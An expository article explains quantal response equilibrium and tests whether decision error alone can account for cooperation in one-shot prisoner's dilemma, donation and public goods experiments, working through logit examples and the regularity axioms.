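# Quantal response equilibrium as an explanation of cooperation in experiments

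## Cooperation that self-interest does not predict

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a model of how people choose in games when everyone makes mistakes, makes them less often when they would lose more, and allows for the mistakes of others. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published it in 1995. Researchers have used it to try to explain a long-standing puzzle from economics laboratories. Experimenters pair anonymous strangers, let each choose once whether to give up some money to help the other, and find that many do, although someone who cared only about her own earnings would not. The helpers may be generous, or they may hold odd beliefs about their partners. Some may also have chosen badly, in which case a theory of mistakes could explain part or even all of the cooperation.

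### The selfish prediction

A game has two or more players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In formal game theory, a payoff measures how much a player values an outcome, which can be a feeling of guilt as well as a sum of money (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). Experimenters can set only the money, so "payoff" here means money, and a selfish player is one who wants as much of it for herself as possible.

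An action's expected payoff is the sum of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If an action pays 12 when the other player does one thing and 4 when he does another, and the two are equally likely, its expected payoff is 8. A best response is an action with the highest expected payoff, given what the player believes about the others. A dominated action pays a player less than some alternative whatever the others do, so a selfish player can rule it out without predicting what they will do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's action is a best response to what the others actually do, so nobody can gain by changing alone. If players randomise, the same condition applies to their probabilities.

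In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Both receive R if they both cooperate and P if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many experimenters also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation yields the largest total. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, an introduction to QRE, use an example with T = 12, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 0. One player's earnings are then:

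| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 7 | 0 |
| Defect | 12 | 4 |

Defecting earns 5 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 4 more against a defector. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the expected payoff is 7p from cooperating and 12p + 4(1 − p) from defecting. Defecting therefore earns 4 + p more, which is at least 4 whatever the value of p. Cooperation is a dominated action, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player earns 4 in that equilibrium but would earn 7 if both cooperated.

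The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma defined by two numbers. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c, and a player who defects changes neither payoff. In the notation above, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, ran an online version in which two people each started with 10 cents and chose whether to keep it or give it up so that the other received 30 cents. If both gave, each finished with 30 cents, and if both kept, each finished with 10. If only one gave, the giver finished with nothing and the keeper with 40. Giving costs 10 cents whatever the partner does, whereas in the table above the cost of cooperating depends on the other player's choice. This makes the donation game convenient for experiments, because the cost of helping and the amount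 of help can be varied separately.

Larger groups can play the linear public goods game. Each of N players has an endowment ω and contributes some part of it, x, to a common pool. Every unit in the pool then pays m to each member of the group, contributors and non-contributors alike. Player i earns

ω − xᵢ + m(x₁ + … + x_N),

where m, the marginal per capita return, lies between 1/N and 1. Since m is below 1, a contributor gets back less than she puts in and loses 1 − m on every unit. Since m is above 1/N, the group as a whole gets back more than a unit. Any positive contribution is therefore a dominated action for a selfish player, and yet everyone does better if all contribute everything than if nobody contributes. Barcelo and Capraro also ran this game, with four players, 10 cents each and m = 0.5. If all four contribute everything, each earns 20 cents. A player who contributes nothing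 while the other three contribute everything earns 25. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10, and a lone full contributor would be left with 5. With two players the game reduces to a donation game in which people can choose how much to give, since each unit costs its contributor 1 − m and brings the other player m.

### What people do instead

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play such a game a hundred times in a row. The two did not settle on constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, objected that a hundred rounds with the same partner are weak evidence of how people play a single round. His objection was reasonable, because in a long sequence even a selfish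 player may cooperate in one round so that her partner will cooperate in later ones.

In one-shot anonymous play, the players meet once and neither learns who the other is. People still cooperate, even though there is no later round in which a favour could be returned and no reputation to protect. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) had about 1,600 online workers each play one of eight prisoner's dilemmas once. Between 47 and 64 percent cooperated, depending on the game. Nottingham students who played all eight games cooperated less, at rates between 28 and 49 percent. It seems unlikely that many of these participants misunderstood the rules, since each had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before choosing.

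The variation in cooperation rates matters as much as their level. If players cared only about their own money, nobody would cooperate, and the relative sizes of T, R, P and S would make no difference so long as their order stayed the same. In practice, cooperation varies with these sizes. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, pooled 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants and found that the amount a cooperator stands to lose when the other player defects explains part of the variation in one-shot cooperation. Researchers disagree about which payoff differences matter most, but hardly anyone now argues that none of them do.

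### Three kinds of explanation

People may cooperate by mistake. A cooperator may want only money and still fail to pick the action that earns the most, particularly when the loss is small. QRE is the best-known theory of this kind. Goeree and colleagues allow the randomness in people's choices to come either from limits on their reasoning or from influences that the researcher cannot observe, so even someone who has just passed a quiz on the payoffs can "err" in this sense.

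Another explanation is that people care about what others receive. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, distinguish several such motives. Some people may want the group's total earnings to be large, and so be drawn to a gift that costs them little and benefits someone else a lot. Some may dislike unequal outcomes. Others may want to treat cooperators well and defectors badly, and will cooperate if they expect cooperation. These motives often lead to the same action, so the motive cannot be identified from a gift alone. People who care about others can also make mistakes, and the claim that error alone explains cooperation is much stronger than the claim that error and concern for others explain it together.

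The remaining possibility is that cooperators hold wrong or unusual beliefs about the other players. In the prisoner's dilemma, optimism alone cannot explain cooperation, because a selfish player who is certain that her partner will cooperate still earns more by defecting. She has to believe that her partner's choice is linked to her own. Capraro and Halpern (2018), in *Translucent Players*, suggest that people think others may detect their intentions. In everyday life a planned betrayal can show in the face, and people may carry that expectation into a laboratory where nobody can see them. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, argue that believing the choices are linked need not be a mistake. In their view, equally rational players in identical positions should expect one another to reach the same decision, which leaves a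 choice between everyone cooperating and everyone defecting.

### Why one game is not enough

Suppose 30 percent of people give in the donation game when giving costs them 10 cents and earns their partner 30. Selfish people who err often enough would produce that rate. So would a population in which 30 percent value a stranger's cent at least a third as much as their own, because for them the partner's 30 cents is worth the 10 it costs. Selfish people would also produce it if 30 percent of them believed that keeping the money would cut their partner's chance of giving by at least 33 percentage points. Because the researcher can adjust a quantity in each account until it fits, a single cooperation rate cannot test any of them.

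Goeree and colleagues accept this about their own theory. With selfish players, QRE can match any cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma as long as it is below one half, and they conclude that such a game taken alone gives the theory "some empirical content, but not much". (Several of the rates in the experiment by Gächter and colleagues were above one half, which is already awkward for the view that mistakes are the whole story.)

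Comparative statics, which describe how a model's prediction changes when one feature of the game changes, offer a better test. If the benefit in the donation game rises from 30 cents to 60 and the cost stays at 10, a selfish player still loses 10 cents by giving, so the rate of giving should not change if only mistakes are at work. Someone who cares about her partner now needs to value his cent at only a sixth of her own, rather than a third, so more people should give. More people who think the two choices are linked should also give, since a weaker link is now enough to make giving profitable. This change can therefore separate mistakes from the other two explanations, but not those two from each other.

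Telling a player what her partner has already chosen might help distinguish generosity from a belief that the choices are linked. Once she knows her partner's choice, that belief no longer gives her a reason to cooperate, but generosity still can. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which about 37 percent of players cooperated without knowing their partner's choice, and only about 10 percent did when they knew it. A simple wish to benefit the partner does not easily explain that drop.

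Raising R in a prisoner's dilemma makes mutual cooperation more valuable relative to mutual defection, but it also reduces the temptation to defect against a cooperator, T − R. Gächter and colleagues point out that several earlier experiments changed both incentives in this way, so when cooperation rose, either could have been responsible. Raising b in a donation game avoids this problem because the cost of cooperating remains c whatever the partner does.

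The same average can result from different individual behavior. Capraro and colleagues had 308 people each make one transfer at one of five ratios of benefit to cost, and the average transfer rose with the ratio. Each person may have a fixed ratio above which they cooperate, so more people cooperate as the ratio grows. Or each person may choose partly at random and become more likely to cooperate as the ratio grows, which is closer to what QRE assumes. Because each person made only one decision, the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

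### The regularities to explain

Capraro and Halpern collected a number of patterns from earlier experiments. With a finding on stakes added, these are the main ones that a theory of cooperation should reproduce:

- Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma falls as it becomes more costly to the cooperator.
- It rises with the benefit that cooperation brings. Contributions to a public good likewise rise with m, although a higher m also makes contributing cheaper, so this second finding mixes two effects.
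- Group size can work in either direction. Barcelo and Capraro found higher contributions in groups of forty than in groups of four when m stayed the same, which means that each contribution did more good in total. When a fixed benefit had to be shared among the other players, groups of eleven cooperated less than pairs. The wider laboratory record is mixed, and Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, found the most cooperation in middle-sized groups when the benefit of extra contributions tailed off.
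- Higher stakes, with all payoffs multiplied by the same amount, seem to change behaviour little. The evidence that Gächter and colleagues cite for this comes from public goods and trust games, and it is thinner than the evidence on cost and benefit. It matters a good deal for any theory in which people make fewer mistakes as mistakes become more expensive.
- Cooperation falls as the bonus or penalty grows in the traveler's dilemma. In this game two players each claim an amount between a minimum and a maximum, and both receive the lower claim, plus a bonus for whoever made it and minus an equal penalty for the other. Cooperating means making a high claim. In the only Nash equilibrium both claim the minimum, whether the bonus is large or small.

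## How quantal response equilibrium works

To derive patterns like these from mistakes, a theory must specify how often people err and how that depends on the payoff they lose by erring. QRE uses a rule from psychology for this and adds a condition on what players expect one another to do.

### Noisy choice

Psychologists used to ask people which of two lights was brighter, or which of two sounds was louder. People seldom got it wrong when the difference was large, but as it shrank, their answers became closer to random. Louis Thurstone in 1927 and Duncan Luce in 1959 built theories of choice that reproduce this pattern. In Thurstone's theory, a person perceives the true strength of each option plus a random amount, and picks whichever seems stronger. Goeree and colleagues' 2018 introduction describes the simplest version of Luce's theory, in which the chance of picking an option is its strength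 divided by the total strength of all the options.

Economists put payoffs in the place of brightness. Take a player who must cooperate or defect, and write π_C and π_D for the expected payoffs. She compares

π_C + ε_C/λ with π_D + ε_D/λ

and takes the larger, where the two ε's are random terms and λ, the precision, is a positive number. The larger λ is, the less the random terms matter. (Many papers use the error parameter μ = 1/λ instead.) She cooperates when ε_D − ε_C is smaller than λ(π_C − π_D). Write Δ for the payoff difference π_C − π_D, and F(x) for the probability that ε_D − ε_C is below x. Then

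Pr(cooperate) = F(λΔ).

Researchers nearly always assume that the random terms are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they come from the same distribution and that knowing one gives no information about the other. Each term is then equally likely to be the larger, so F(0) = 1/2. The action with the higher expected payoff is therefore always the more likely choice, and selfish players cooperate less than half the time in any prisoner's dilemma. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proved that QRE can match any pattern of choices once researchers partly relax the i.i.d. assumption, which started a dispute over whether the theory is testable.

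The shape of F depends on the distribution of the random terms. Normally distributed terms give the probit model. The usual choice is the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, because it leads to a simple formula, the logit:

Pr(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λΔ)) = exp(λπ_C) / (exp(λπ_C) + exp(λπ_D)).

With more than two actions, the denominator has one such term for each action. At λ = 0.4, a player choosing between two actions picks the better one 60 percent of the time if it pays 1 more, 83 percent if it pays 4 more and 98 percent if it pays 10 more.

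The same formula can also be derived without random terms. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) derives it from a player who gives up some expected payoff to keep her choices spread out, where entropy measures the spread. In that paper, λ stands for the amount of noise, so it corresponds to μ here.

### Expectations that allow for error

The brightness of a light does not depend on what anyone else does. In a game, the expected payoff of an action depends on the choices of the other players, and those are noisy too. QRE closes the circle by requiring that each player's choice probabilities be a quantal response to the probabilities with which the others really choose. Nash equilibrium has the same structure, with best responses in place of quantal ones. In a symmetric game with two actions, where everyone cooperates with probability p, the condition is

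p = F(λΔ(p)).

The p on the right is what players believe about each other, and the p on the left is what they do. A solution is a fixed point, a value of p at which players' behaviour matches their beliefs.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that such an equilibrium always exists. When there is only a single probability p, the right-hand side is continuous in p, above 0 when p is 0 and below 1 when p is 1, so it must equal p somewhere in between.

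They also proved that logit QRE approaches Nash equilibrium as λ grows without limit and the error goes to zero, though it approaches only some of the Nash equilibria. In almost every game, a researcher can start from random choice at λ = 0, follow the equilibrium as λ rises, and arrive at exactly one of them. Zhang (2016) extended this selection result beyond the logit in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so the convergence result implies that cooperation between selfish players must disappear as their precision grows.

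The condition on beliefs is demanding. It requires people to know how often others err, which seems plausible after many rounds of practice and less so for strangers who play once. In the prisoner's dilemma this turns out to matter little, as the following example shows. (Games in which players move in turn need a separate version, agent QRE, which *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) introduced.)

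### A worked example

The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 12, 7, 4 and 0 comes from an experiment by the economists James Andreoni and John Miller. Defecting in that game, as shown earlier, earns 4 + p more than cooperating, so the payoff difference is

Δ(p) = −4 − p,

and the logit equilibrium condition becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(4 + p))).

No algebraic trick isolates p, but repeated substitution finds it quickly. Set λ = 0.4, start from the belief that the other player is equally likely to do either, work out the response, and use that response as the next belief:

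| Belief about the other player | Payoff difference Δ | Resulting probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | −4.5000 | 0.1419 |
| 0.1419 | −4.1419 | 0.1602 |
| 0.1602 | −4.1602 | 0.1592 |
| 0.1592 | −4.1592 | 0.1593 |
| 0.1593 | −4.1593 | 0.1593 |

In equilibrium, players cooperate about 16 percent of the time. The numbers overshoot slightly on the way because a player who expects less cooperation also loses less by cooperating, and so errs a little more often. Whatever she believes, her probability of cooperating stays between 12 and 17 percent, so nearly all of the prediction comes from the noise rather than the equilibrium condition.

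Substitution does not work this well in every game. *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* (Zhuang, Di and Wu, 2014) shows that some equilibria are unstable, so repeated responses do not settle on them. *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) reports prisoner's dilemmas with several logit equilibria at intermediate precision. Neither problem arises here, because at λ = 0.4 a change in belief changes the response by at most a tenth as much. The sequence therefore converges to the same point from any start.

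Other values of λ give very different amounts of cooperation in the same game:

| Precision λ | Equilibrium cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 39% |
| 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 4 | about 1 in 9 million |

At λ = 0 the payoffs drop out of the formula and players cooperate half the time. At λ = 4 the exponent is a little over 16, and players almost never cooperate. According to Goeree and colleagues, Andreoni and Miller's participants cooperated 10 to 20 percent of the time when they met a new partner each round, excluding the first and last rounds. Any λ between about 0.33 and 0.54 gives a rate in that range. This is only weak support for the theory, because the theory doesn't fix λ in advance.

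### Mistakes or unobserved tastes

Haile and colleagues give two interpretations of the random terms. A random term may be the error a player makes in estimating an action's value to her, perhaps because the calculation takes effort. Or it may be something she cares about that the researcher left out of the payoffs.

The division is older than QRE. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), Thurstone and Luce belong to a psychological tradition that treats choice as inherently random. The economist Daniel McFadden gave the logit formula its standard economic derivation while studying choices such as how to travel to work. He assumed instead that each person picks what she likes best, and that her choices look random because the analyst cannot see everything that people like.

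If the random terms represent tastes, players in a QRE make no mistakes. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) showed in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games* that QRE is equivalent to equilibrium in a Bayesian game in which each player knows her own full payoffs but only the distribution of other people's. In the worked example, the 16 percent who cooperate either misjudged the payoff difference between the two actions by more than 4.16 units or had a private reason to cooperate worth more than 4.16 units to them. Both interpretations give the same formula and the same frequencies, so more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

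Choices between menus could, at least in principle, show whether the noise is error or taste. *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (Ke, 2018) considers people who first choose a menu and later choose from it. Suppose a player can take 5 for certain or face a choice between 5 and 1, again with logit noise at λ = 0.4. If the noise is error, she will wrongly take the 1 about 17 percent of the time, so the choice is worth only 4.33 to her and she should avoid it. If the noise is taste, she may turn out to prefer the option labelled 1, so the choice is worth 5.46, more than the certain 5. Expecting to make mistakes can therefore lead someone to want fewer options, which varying tastes never do. One-shot cooperation experiments do not include the stage in which people choose a menu.

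QRE is not a theory of altruism, even if its random terms are read as unobserved tastes. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) mentions altruism among the things that the terms might reflect. But i.i.d. terms are as likely to favour defecting as cooperating, and their size does not depend on how much the partner gains. Generosity favours cooperation, and should favour it more strongly when the partner gains more. A researcher who wants to include generosity therefore has to write it into the payoffs, which gives the altruism-plus-error model. If the payoffs include only money, the result is the pure-error model, whether the random terms are read as mistakes or as unobserved tastes.

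### Precision is measured per unit of money

The exponent λΔ must have no units. Since Δ is an amount of money, λ is measured per unit of money, so a precision of 0.4 for each dollar is the same as 0.004 for each cent. Estimates of λ can be compared only when they are expressed in the same unit of money.

Multiplying every payoff by ten while λ stays fixed has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. In the worked example, this would cut predicted cooperation from 16 percent to one in nine million. The evidence that higher stakes change behaviour little is thin, but it hardly suggests so large a fall. A defender of the logit model can reply that λ falls when stakes rise. That may well be true, but then an estimate of λ from a low-stakes game is of little use for predicting behaviour in a high-stakes one.

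In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues concede that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They suggest that in such cases the random term should multiply the payoff instead of adding to it. This leads back to Luce's rule, in which the chance of choosing an action is proportional to its expected payoff raised to some power. They cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt with payoffs from several dollars to several hundred. Choices did not become less variable as payoffs rose, and Luce's rule fitted better.

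Luce's rule, oddly, changes its prediction when the same amount is added to every payoff. With a power of one, the Andreoni-Miller game has an equilibrium with 20 percent cooperation, which stays at 20 percent if all payoffs are ten times larger. (There is a second equilibrium with no cooperation, because cooperating with someone certain to defect pays nothing.) But adding 10 to every payoff, as if the experimenter had raised the fee for turning up, increases cooperation to 43 percent, although nobody's incentives have changed. The logit prediction would stay the same. Neither rule looks right for every change in payoffs, and the logit is doubtful mainly when stakes differ a lot between the games being compared.

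### Doing without the logit form

The logit has other questionable features. Ke points out that it makes a person equally error-prone at every level of payoff, so if she picks 1 over 0 nine times in ten, she must also pick 101 over 100 nine times in ten. The logit also fixes the odds between any two actions, whatever other actions are available. If the experimenter gave the players in the worked example two identical buttons for cooperating and one for defecting, the predicted rate of cooperation at λ = 0.4 would rise from 16 to 27 percent.

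The 2005 paper offers a way to keep QRE without these commitments. A quantal response is regular if it satisfies four axioms:

- **Interiority:** every action has some chance of being the one chosen.
- **Continuity:** probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs and never jump.
- **Responsiveness:** if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

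A regular QRE is a fixed point of response functions that satisfy interiority, continuity, responsiveness and monotonicity. Interiority means that the model gives every available action a positive probability. Continuity guarantees that an equilibrium exists. Most of the economic content comes from the other two conditions. Responsiveness constrains how choice probabilities change when an experimenter changes a payoff, and monotonicity prevents a dominated action from being the most likely choice.

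Logit and probit models with i.i.d. random terms satisfy the axioms, and so do many rules that no model with added random terms can produce. Some models with random terms violate them. For example, suppose three actions have expected payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, and the random term on the worst action is far more variable than those on the other two. The worst action will sometimes look like the best, while the middle one almost never will, so people in this model choose the worst action more often than the middle one. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

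The axioms show which predictions depend on the logit. The figure of 16 percent depends on it entirely. Monotonicity alone implies that cooperation stays below one half in the same game, so no regular QRE with selfish players can explain a rate above that. The axioms can be quite restrictive. In one asymmetric game of matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other if they differ, regular QRE permits only a sixth of all possible combinations of choice probabilities.

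Logit QRE is more restrictive still. *M Equilibrium* (2018) describes a game in which other regular responses can produce a region of behaviour that logit QRE cannot, even if the two players have different precisions. A poor logit fit in such a game might be due to the formula rather than the idea that people err less when errors would reduce their payoffs more. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022) take a middle course by adding symmetry requirements to the regularity axioms without choosing a particular formula. They work out the resulting predictions for almost all games with two players and two actions.

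## What error alone predicts about cooperation

An experimenter can derive several predictions about cooperation from the pure-error model before collecting data. Some hold for almost any form of error, while others require precision to stay the same across games or random terms to be added to payoffs, as in the logit.

In a prisoner's dilemma where the other player cooperates with probability p, a selfish player who cooperates instead of defecting changes her expected payoff by

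Δ(p) = −[p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)].

By cooperating, a player earns T − R less than she would by defecting if the other player cooperates, and P − S less if the other player defects. In the Andreoni-Miller game these differences are 5 and 4.

### The ceiling at one half

Both costs are positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so Δ(p) is negative for every p. Cooperation is therefore always less likely than defection, both with i.i.d. random terms and in any regular QRE. More noise moves the probability of cooperation closer to one half but never above it. Capraro and Halpern make this argument against QRE for the donation game, where it holds for every b, c and λ.

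The argument holds even if players have wrong beliefs or are not equally error-prone. A player who is far too optimistic about her partner still has a negative Δ, so she cooperates less than half the time. Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, show that a population with mixed noise levels acts on average like a single player who satisfies the regularity axioms. If every player's cooperation rate is below one half, the average is too.

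There are two ways to exceed the ceiling. One is to drop the assumption that errors are i.i.d., but Goeree and colleagues (2005) describe how easily this can go wrong. In a donation game where giving costs 1, suppose players always value keeping the money correctly, but overvalue giving by 2 nine times in ten and undervalue it by 18 the tenth time. Their errors average zero, yet they give 90 percent of the time. Anyone who proposes such errors has to explain why people overvalue giving in particular, and that explanation will probably closely resemble an appeal to generosity.

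The other way to raise the ceiling is to add actions. For example, a duplicate button for cooperating raises it to two thirds, the rate that random choice then produces. Hilbe (2010), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, proves that a similar problem affects any theory whose predictions vary smoothly with payoffs and which never ranks a dominated action highest. In some games, such a theory's predictions must change when a researcher merely lists one of the opponent's actions twice. The ceiling of one half therefore applies to games with one cooperative action and one selfish action, but does not limit the total share of people who cooperate when there are several cooperative actions.

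### Which payoffs matter

Raising T − R or P − S makes Δ(p) more negative, so cooperation falls. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, state this prediction for games rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0. (With logit errors, every prisoner's dilemma has exactly one equilibrium in which both players behave alike, so there is no ambiguity about which rate falls.)

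An extra unit of P − S always lowers cooperation more than an extra unit of T − R, because P − S has weight 1 − p in the formula, T − R has weight p, and p is below one half. In the Andreoni-Miller game at λ = 0.4, the model predicts 15.9 percent cooperation. Increasing T by 2 lowers this to 14.5 percent, while reducing S by 2 lowers it to 8.6 percent.

Arigapudi and colleagues count the prediction about T − R against QRE, because cooperation in Mengel's pooled data falls with P − S but does not seem to depend on T − R. How strongly this counts against QRE depends on the cooperation rate. When 16 percent of choices are cooperative, the effect of T − R under QRE should be only a fifth as large as that of P − S, and an experiment could easily miss it. At 37 percent, the average in the one-shot sessions they summarise, it should be nearly three fifths as large.

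The gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, does not appear in the formula. Adding 10 to both R and T in the Andreoni-Miller game raises the earnings of two cooperators to 17 each, against 4 each for two defectors, but predicted cooperation stays at 16 percent because T − R and P − S are unchanged. Raising only R, from 7 to 9, increases predicted cooperation to 18 percent, but only because it reduces T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator.

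If a player learns her partner's choice before making her own, the formula predicts that, in the same game at λ = 0.4, she will cooperate 12 percent of the time with a known cooperator and 17 percent with a known defector. This is the reverse of reciprocity, and it happens whenever T − R is larger than P − S. If she doesn't know her partner's choice, her rate must lie between those two. Shafir and Tversky found that players cooperated much less when they knew their partner's choice, which is hard to reconcile with a single λ. Perhaps uncertainty makes the problem harder and so lowers precision, but that would be an additional assumption.

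### The donation game: the benefit drops out

In the donation game, a cooperator expects to earn pb − c and a defector expects pb. The difference is

Δ = −c,

and so the logit rate of cooperation is

1 / (1 + exp(λc)).

With λ = 1 and c = 1, the predicted cooperation rate is 27 percent whether b is 2 or 10, because neither b nor p appears in the formula. Players' beliefs about each other therefore don't affect the prediction, and the equilibrium requirement that those beliefs be correct doesn't change it.

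This is probably the most useful prediction for testing the pure-error model, because adjusting λ cannot make the model fit data that contradict it. A larger λ lowers cooperation equally at every b.

The prediction needs one assumption beyond regularity. When b rises, the expected payoffs of both actions go up by the same amount, and the regularity axioms do not determine how people respond to that. In models that add random terms to payoffs, adding a constant to every payoff leaves choice probabilities unchanged. Friedman and Mauersberger make this property, translation invariance, one of their axioms.

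Under Luce's rule, the probability of giving depends on the ratio of the expected payoffs from giving and keeping, rather than on their difference. Take the donation game in which giving up 10 cents brings the partner 30. With a power of one, Luce's rule has an equilibrium with 33 percent giving, which rises to 42 percent if the partner receives 60 cents instead. A theory of error can therefore predict more cooperation when the benefit to the partner is larger. This happens because players expect to receive more from their partners, so the 10 cents they could save is small by comparison. A flat payment of 15 cents to everyone in the original game would also raise giving to 42 percent. An experimenter could use such a payment to test whether the benefit to others matters or only the chooser's overall income.

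The predicted effect of cost depends much less on the form of the error. Friedman and Mauersberger prove that, when errors are symmetric across players and actions, whoever faces the larger payoff difference chooses the better action more often. If giving costs one player 1 and another player 3, the second player must give less often, whether the errors are logit, probit or a mixture. Regular QRE without these symmetry conditions allows the opposite, because the choices of the player with the higher cost can be much noisier.

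### Raising the stakes

If λ is fixed, raising the stakes has the same effect as raising λ, so it reduces cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. With λ = 1 and c = 1, doubling the stakes in the donation game cuts cooperation from 27 to 12 percent, and multiplying them by ten cuts it to about 1 in 22,000. Because b has no effect, doubling c alone should reduce cooperation as much as doubling both b and c. A person who weighs her own cost against her partner's gain would respond very differently to these two changes, because giving becomes a worse bargain only when c alone doubles.

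The stakes prediction depends heavily on the precision λ being fixed. In the learning model of *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023), precision adjusts to the game, so rescaling all payoffs changes precision but not the predicted choices. The model can also predict a weaker response to other incentives. In one of its examples, a change that strengthens the incentive to stop a game early reduces precision from 0.30 to 0.23, so behaviour changes less than it would at fixed precision.

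Differences between people can also weaken the effect of stakes. Suppose a quarter of players choose at random whatever the payoffs are, and the rest have λ = 1. The group as a whole cooperates 33 percent of the time at the original stakes, and 12.5 percent at ten times the stakes or higher, because the random choosers still cooperate half the time. If high stakes turn out to matter little, this would be strong evidence against a single fixed precision for everyone, but weaker evidence against error as an explanation of cooperation.

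### Contributions to a public good

A linear public goods game usually allows many levels of contribution. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, treat the contribution x as any amount between 0 and the endowment ω. Choice probabilities then become a density proportional to exp(λπ(x)), where π(x) is the expected payoff from contributing x.

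Player i's expected payoff is ω − x + mx, plus m times whatever she expects the others to contribute. Neither the endowment ω nor the amount she expects from others depends on her own choice. Both multiply the density by the same factor at every x, and the factor disappears when the density is scaled to have a total probability of one. Only −(1 − m)x is left. Writing r for λ(1 − m), the density is

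f(x) = r exp(−rx) / (1 − exp(−rω)), for x between 0 and ω.

This is a truncated exponential distribution, an exponential curve cut off at the endowment. Its mean is

1/r − ω / (exp(rω) − 1).

(The notation in the original paper can cause confusion. Anderson and colleagues use λ for the rate of the density, (1 − m)/μ, which is r here. Their λ depends on m, whereas precision does not.)

When ω = 1 and λ = 2, raising m from 0.3 to 0.75 lowers r from 1.4 to 0.5 and raises the average contribution from 39 to 46 percent of the endowment. Contributing by mistake costs less at the higher m, so people make larger mistakes.

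Anderson and colleagues collect the general results in their Proposition 1:

- Contributions rise with m.
- They rise with the amount of error when m is below 1. When m is above 1, contributing everything is the selfish choice and error reduces contributions.
- They do not depend on the number of players.
- They rise with the endowment.

Here "rise" means more than a higher average. For any amount between 0 and the endowment, the probability that a player contributes more than that amount goes up. The proof for m and for error uses the probability of contributing at most x,

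(1 − exp(−rx)) / (1 − exp(−rω)).

This increases with r because (exp(rω) − 1)/ω is always larger than (exp(rx) − 1)/x. An exponential curve gets steeper, so its average slope from 0 to ω exceeds its average slope from 0 to x. A higher m or a lower λ reduces r, which raises contributions.

When m is below 1, the density slopes downward, so the average contribution must be less than half the endowment. This is the public goods version of the ceiling, but it limits only the average, so more than half of the players can still contribute something. For example, if players with an endowment of 1 choose among eleven amounts in steps of 0.1, with m = 0.3 and λ = 2, 83 percent contribute something and the average contribution is 37 percent of the endowment.

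The average contribution also depends on which options players have. If the same players can contribute only everything or nothing, the pure-error model predicts that 20 percent will contribute, making the average contribution 20 percent of the endowment instead of 39, even though each unit contributed costs the same. The average is lower because the all-or-nothing game rules out partial contributions, which are mistakes that lose a player less money than contributing everything.

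The downward slope means that zero should be the most common contribution and the full endowment the least common. At m = 0.3 and λ = 2, contributions near zero are about four times as likely as those near the full endowment. According to Capraro and Halpern, actual contributions typically cluster at zero, half and the full endowment. A liking for round numbers might explain the cluster at half, but error alone does not obviously explain the cluster at the full endowment.

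A larger endowment raises the predicted average contribution but lowers it as a percentage of the endowment, which is how experimenters usually report it. With m = 0.3 and λ = 2, doubling the endowment from 1 to 2 raises the average contribution from 0.39 to 0.58, but the percentage falls from 39 to 29. Doubling all the payoffs while keeping the number of tokens fixed reduces the percentage by the same amount, because in both cases contributing everything costs twice as much money as before.

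Group size affects contributions only when it changes m. Suppose the experimenter doubles whatever is in the pool and divides it equally, so that m = 2/N. Moving from groups of 4 to groups of 40 then reduces m from 0.5 to 0.05, and the average contribution at λ = 2 falls from 42 to 35 percent. It falls only because each contributor gets back less of her own money.

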